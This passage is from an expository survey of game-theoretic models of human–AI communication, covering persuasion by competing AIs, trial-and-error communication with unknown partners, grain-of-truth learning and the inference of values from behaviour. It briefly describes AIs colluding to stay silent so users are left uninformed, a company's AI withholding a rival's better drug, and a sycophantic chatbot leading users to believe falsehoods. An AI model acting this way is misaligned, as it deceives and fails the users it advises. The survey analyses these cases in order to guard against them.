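The original theorems assume a single user and AIs that all have the same evidence. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) relaxes both assumptions. In its model, each user picks one AI, and each company cares about what all the users do. It also requires only some of the AIs to meet the condition, so others can enter the market without weakening the guarantee.

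If companies can give each user a different conversation rule, every user does nearly as well as with an aligned AI in every equilibrium. This assumes that each company's utility is a sum of separate parts, one for each user, and that each user's utility is close to a weighted sum of the companies' parts for that user. The proof is almost the same as before. A company can offer one user better advice without changing what it tells anyone else, so if a user is doing badly, some company will gain by making the offer.

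The guarantee can fail if a company must use the same rule for everyone, as with a model that anyone can download. In one of the paper's examples, two users want to identify a state that both AIs know. A correct answer is worth 1 to a user, declining to answer is worth 0.1, and there are too many states for guessing to be worthwhile. AI 1 gains 1/3 if user 1 answers correctly and 2/3 if user 2 declines. AI 2 has the same preferences with the users swapped. If both AIs say nothing, both users decline and each AI gets 2/3. An AI that revealed the state to everyone would get only 1/3, so neither reveals it, and each user gets 0.1.

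With personal rules, AI 1 would tell user 1 and AI 2 would tell user 2. Each user would get 1, and each AI would get 1/3. Both AIs would be better off if they agreed to stay silent, so personalisation protects the users only if the AIs don't collude.

A stronger condition restores the guarantee for shared rules when the AIs can reveal everything they know. It requires each AI's utility to be close to a weighted sum of the users' own utilities. Each user can then lose at most 2ε/λ, where λ is the largest weight any AI gives that user. Collina and colleagues estimated these weights for language models and American political groups. Even for the best single model, 1/λ was about 7 for the group it served worst, so an ε of 0.05 would allow a loss of 0.7. For some models, 1/λ for their worst-served group was above 10,000. Adding one or two more models greatly reduced this figure because different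 models served different groups well.

When the AIs have different evidence, the follow-up compares the user's result with what an aligned AI could achieve using only the information shared by all the AIs in the qualifying group. Suppose the maker of drug A has an unpublished trial showing a side effect, and only its own AI has access to it. The rival would like to tell the doctor about the side effect but can't, because it hasn't seen the trial, and the guarantee doesn't cover the side effect.

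*Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) studies senders who each see a different part of the truth. It gives the human more power by letting them commit in advance to a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action based on the reports. For any prior, the human can then make truthful reporting an equilibrium and still get the highest possible payoff. The result does not guarantee this outcome in every equilibrium.

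### What everyone must know in advance

All of Collina and colleagues' theorems assume a common prior. The follow-up loosens this a little by requiring each user to know only the probabilities that relate each AI's evidence, taken separately, to the user's own evidence and to the state. But these probabilities still have to come from one prior that everyone shares.

The proof needs a common prior when it adds up the AIs' expected utilities, because expectations under different priors do not add up to an expectation of the weighted sum of utilities. In the earlier example of drugs A and B, suppose each AI can either name the better drug or say nothing. The companies choose the rules before any patient arrives. If both AIs say nothing, the doctor uses the older treatment and everyone gets 0.7. With a common prior of 50%, each AI would expect 0.9 from naming the better drug, so both would want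 to name it.

Now suppose the doctor still thinks the drugs are equally likely to be the better one, but each company gives its own drug only a 20% chance. AI A's expected utility from naming the better drug is then 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.6, and AI B's is the same. Both do better by saying nothing, so silence is an equilibrium, and the doctor's expected utility stays at 0.7 instead of rising to 0.9. The AIs' utilities still average exactly to the doctor's, so the convex-hull condition holds with ε = 0, and only the common prior is missing.

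The AIs must also commit to their rules, and the human must understand those rules. Collina and colleagues defend the commitment assumption by arguing that a model's weights are expensive to change and stay fixed once it is deployed. They accept that models of cheap talk may fit better as AI agents remember more and adapt over time. Cheap talk always has an equilibrium in which the human ignores every message, so no condition on the AIs' aims could then guarantee a good result in every equilibrium.

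The rules are also hard to understand, because the human has to infer from each answer what the AI would have said in other states. Finding the best response to several such rules is computationally hard in the worst case. A person who averages recommendations, as in Liu and Sinchaisri's model, may get little protection from a second AI, because an adviser that is sure the person will consult it can cancel the other AI's effect.

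## Cooperation with an unknown partner: checkable success and beliefs that allow for the truth

Collina and colleagues' guarantees assume that the human understands the rules the AIs have committed to. People often know much less about an AI. They may not know what it wants, what it believes or how it interprets their messages. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) proves that a user in this position can still reach a goal with any partner that could help somebody reach it, as long as the user can tell whether the current approach is working.

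### Trying strategies until one works

One of their examples has two printers, one that prints every bit it receives and one that prints the opposite bit. A user who doesn't know which printer is connected and never sees the pages has no strategy that works with both, because any message that is right for one is wrong for the other. A user who sees the pages can send the bits unchanged and start reversing them if the first page comes out wrong.

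The general theorem concerns an endless series of tasks, and the user succeeds if only finitely many of them fail. It relies on these definitions:

- A partner is *helpful* if some user strategy succeeds with it, whatever has happened between them before.
- *Sensing* is a rule by which the user judges, from what it has seen so far, whether its current strategy is working.
- Sensing is *safe* if it never permanently stops reporting failure while the user sticks to a failing strategy.
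- Sensing is *viable* if, for every partner the user might face, there is some strategy for which the reports of failure stop after a known grace period.

The user lists all the strategies it could use, for example all computer programs in order of length, and starts with the first. Each strategy gets a grace period, because earlier failed attempts may have after-effects. If sensing indicates failure after that period, the user moves on to the next strategy. Safety means the user cannot stay with a failing strategy forever. Viability means that for some strategy on the list, sensing will never indicate failure after the grace period. So the user eventually settles on that strategy or on an earlier one that also works. If sensing sometimes wrongly indicates failure, the user can go through the list in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and so on, which returns to every strategy infinitely often.

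This method would solve the problem of the red and green buttons, in which slightly different priors meant that the human got the wrong drink every time. After one wrong drink, the human could swap which button they press for each drink. If the AI also changed how it interpreted the buttons after every mistake, the human might keep getting the wrong drink, but only until they tried keeping the same code after a failure.

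The user's prior beliefs can still suggest which strategies to try first. The user succeeds at once if those beliefs are right, and after some extra failures if they are wrong.

The partner doesn't need to share the user's goal either. Goldreich and colleagues extend the theorem to two parties with their own goals, such as a user who wants a service and a server that wants payment. If each uses a trial-and-error strategy of this kind, and each one's strategy is helpful to the other, both reach their goals. In *Universal Semantic Communication II*, an earlier version of the theory, Juba and Sudan (2009) describe the condition as goals that are "verifiable and compatible". The AI in the opening section that scored whenever the human guessed a coin wrongly does not meet this condition, because its goal is incompatible with the human's.

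### A partner with a password

Trying every strategy can take a very long time. Suppose a partner ignores every message that doesn't begin with a certain 20-bit password. The partner is still helpful, because a user who knew the password would succeed. But there are 2²⁰ (about a million) possible passwords, and a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one.

Suppose someone picks the password at random and the user can try one per round. In the first 2¹⁹ rounds the user can try at most half the passwords, so there is at least a 50% chance that all of these rounds fail. The average number of failures is therefore at least 2¹⁸, or 262,144, and some password must be at least as bad as the average. Each additional bit in the password doubles this number. No strategy can avoid this many failures if the user has to be ready for any password. Goldreich and colleagues conjecture that some natural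 classes of partners are much easier to work with, and they present their own method as a proof of what is possible, not as something to build.

To count as helpful, a partner must also be one with which the user can still succeed after any history of mistakes. This condition fails for an AI that locks itself permanently after three wrong passwords, and for a doctor's series of experiments on one patient if a wrong treatment can kill. The theorem applies best to a long series of similar tasks where the user can recover from mistakes, which is also where calibration worked.

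### How good the check has to be

For a task that the user performs only once, sensing is necessary as well as sufficient. The user has to decide when to stop, and if a strategy succeeds with every partner in some class, its stopping rule is a reliable test of success. In an endless series of tasks, a user can sometimes do without a test. Suppose a user needs one correct page per day and doesn't mind wasting paper. Each day, the user can print the page in all the file formats used the day before, plus a new one. From some day on, the pile will always contain a correct page, even if the user never finds out which one it is.

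Knowing that a partner is helpful does not allow a less strict check if the check must detect failure within a bounded time and the class of helpful partners is broad enough. We can modify any malicious partner so that it behaves the same way when messages are short but gives real help when they begin with a long string of filler. The modified partner is helpful, since a user who adds the filler will succeed. But a user who sends short messages gets the same responses as from the malicious partner. A check that protects this user against all helpful partners therefore has to protect against malicious ones too.

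Sometimes the user can check answers with the partner's help. If the user wants answers to a problem in PSPACE, the class that debate can also handle, it can require the partner to give an interactive proof, in which the user's random questions are very likely to expose a false claim. According to Goldreich and colleagues, Juba and Sudan showed that a user can overcome the lack of a common language this way if the partner can solve the hardest problems in PSPACE, and that this is impossible for problems outside the class.

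The check protects only the goal that the user specified. In the earlier example, the AI's maker sells a drug that cures 60% of patients, while a rival's cures 80%. A doctor who aims for a recovery rate of 50% will be satisfied with the maker's drug. One who aims for 70% will notice the failure in the records and try other questions, one of which may lead the AI to mention the rival's drug. One who aims for 90% will reject every strategy, because no partner can help the doctor reach that rate. The doctor therefore needs a good idea of what recovery rate is achievable, but doesn't need to know anything about the AI's motives.

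### Learning to predict the other player

A player can also form beliefs about an unknown partner's strategy and update them as the partner acts. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, study an infinitely repeated game in which players know their own payoffs and always choose a best response to their beliefs about the others' strategies. The players' priors can differ, and their theorem requires only that each player's beliefs do not rule out what will actually happen. This is the condition from Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on merging opinions, applied to the play of the game. Beliefs meet it if they give the others' true strategies some positive probability, however small, which economists call a *grain of truth*. The players then learn to predict the course of play and eventually play almost as they would in some equilibrium.

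A grain of truth in a player's initial beliefs is enough to limit the expected number of large forecasting errors. A player who gives the true strategy an initial weight w gives any series of moves at least w times its true probability. The expected logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the player's therefore never exceeds ln(1/w), however long the game lasts. Each round in which the player's forecast is off by more than ten percentage points adds at least 0.02 to this expected logarithm. The expected number of such rounds is thus at most about 345 if w is one in a thousand, and about 690 if it is one in a million.

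This is far fewer than the 262,144 failures in the password example, but the errors are of a different kind. A user who doesn't know the password can correctly predict the partner's silence and still get no help. If the user thinks guessing is not worth the effort, the two are already in equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem guarantees that the players will come to predict each other's play, but the equilibrium they reach may be bad for both.

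### Why the grain of truth is hard to get

A player can give positive weight to a long list of strategies and still leave out the one its partner chooses, because the partner is choosing a best response to its own beliefs. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proves that in many games, if the players' lists are reasonably even-handed, each player chooses a strategy that the other was certain it would not play.

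An example from Nachbar uses the game of Matching Pennies, played here by a human and an AI. In each round, both show heads or tails, and the human wins if the coins match while the AI wins if they differ. Each believes that the other always shows heads, always shows tails, or tosses a fair coin every time. The human's best plan is to see what the AI shows first and then show that side forever. If the AI always shows the same side, this wins every later round, and if the AI is tossing a coin, all plans do equally well. For the same reason, the AI's best plan is to show the opposite of the human's first choice forever, so each player's best plan is one that the other has ruled out.

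Suppose both show heads in the first round. From then on the human always shows heads and the AI always shows tails. The only explanation on the human's list for a partner that showed heads once and then tails is that it is tossing a coin. So the human loses every round after the first and remains certain that the AI's choices are random.

Adding these two plans to the lists would not solve the problem, because the best response to the longer lists would be even more complicated. For any strategy s that doesn't use randomness, some other strategy s′ makes s lose every round. If the lists are even-handed, s′ will be on the human's list of what the AI might do whenever s is on the AI's list of what the human might do. If s is the best plan, the human must be unable to learn to predict s′, because a human who could would abandon s after losing for a while. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar,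 2003) generalises the result.

This argument is weaker for players whose interests partly coincide. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, points out that players only have to learn to predict strategies that a partner might sensibly use. In one of Norman's examples, both players get nothing if they choose the same action. If they choose different ones, both get 1 or both get 2, depending on who chooses which. If one player always picks H, a partner could keep that player's payoff at zero by always picking H too, but the partner would also get nothing, so the player can safely give that behaviour a probability of zero. Norman shows that beliefs and best responses can then be consistent in many coordination games, though not in Matching Pennies. A human and an AI that mainly need to settle on a common way of working are closer to the coordination case.

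### Beliefs that include equally clever partners

Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein proposed a much more general solution in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). They wanted a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class itself. Such a class is hard to construct because the requirement is circular. If each player can compute what the other will do, a player that always does the opposite of what the other predicts makes every prediction wrong.

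They use a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it is more likely to output heads than tails, then does the opposite of what the answer suggests. Any definite answer would be false, so the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability. The program then outputs heads half the time, and neither answer is wrong. In Matching Pennies, two players who both reason with the oracle can end up choosing at random in the same way, without being told to. This is probably why Nachbar's argument doesn't apply to the class, since the argument requires a non-random version of each strategy to be available as well.

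*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that a Bayesian agent with beliefs over such a class keeps a grain of truth even when its environment contains other equally powerful Bayesian agents. But according to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), the 2016 solution did not fully state or prove an answer to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The 2025 paper supplies the missing proof. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with beliefs over the class converge to approximate equilibrium.

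The players may also not know what game they are playing. Wyeth and colleagues address this with *Thompson sampling*. A player picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. The player will therefore sometimes try an unlikely password that an ordinary Bayesian might never think worth trying. Players who use this method converge to approximate equilibrium in any computable game. Convergence concerns only how well they play from the situation they have reached, so it doesn't undo any permanent damage from their experiments.

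These players need a commonly known oracle, though not a common prior over each other's strategies. Many different oracles would be consistent, and in a game with several equilibria they could give different answers. If a human's oracle predicted that everyone would drive on the left and the AI's predicted the right, each would reason consistently but be wrong about what the other would do. The oracle is also impractical. Wyeth and colleagues show that a program can approximate it ever more closely, but the program cannot in general compute how close it has come.

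### Why behaviour does not reveal values

Even a player who predicts someone perfectly may not know what that person wants. Suppose somebody can have tea or coffee each morning and always chooses tea. At least three explanations fit:

| Value of tea | Value of coffee | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Always takes the better drink |
| 0 | 1 | Always takes the worse drink |
| 0 | 0 | Takes tea out of habit |

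All three explanations predict that the person will choose tea tomorrow and every day after that. But a helpful AI should bring tea if the person prefers tea, and coffee if the person prefers coffee but reliably picks the worse drink. If the person doesn't care, it need not bring either. Asking the person doesn't settle which explanation is true, because answering is also behaviour, and someone who reliably picks the worse drink might also reliably give the wrong answer.

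Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). Any behaviour is compatible with any values, given a suitable account of how the person turns values into actions. One such account is that the person ignores their values and behaves as observed.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour doesn't help much. Any complete explanation contains enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. Adding one line to that program, "the person values doing exactly this", gives a complete explanation in which the person never makes a mistake. Reversing both the values and the way of choosing gives the opposite explanation and takes only a few more symbols. The true account of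 a human being, with real goals and particular weaknesses, is probably longer than either. An AI that relied on simplicity might therefore conclude that a patient who forgot a pill had wanted to miss it.

The problem goes away only if the AI assumes something about how people err, and even a modest assumption can help. If the AI assumes that people take the drink they prefer more than half the time, it can conclude that someone who chooses tea on 90% of mornings prefers tea. To find out how strongly, it has to assume more. Under the model of erratic choice from the off-switch game, choosing tea 90% of the time means that tea is worth 2.2β more than coffee. The difference is 2.2 if β is 1 and 22 if β is 10, and these choices alone do not show which value of β is right. Assistance games avoid the difficulty because they give the AI a model of how the human acts on each possible goal, in addition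 to giving both players the same reward.

The trial-and-error method doesn't require the AI to work out the human's values, because the human judges the results. But it too makes an assumption about human error, since sensing is safe only if people keep noticing when their goals are not being met. The users in Chandra and colleagues' simulations who became confident of a falsehood while talking to a sycophantic chatbot would have reported that the conversation was going well. If an AI can satisfy people with an outcome that doesn't serve their goals, they will stop trying other strategies too early.
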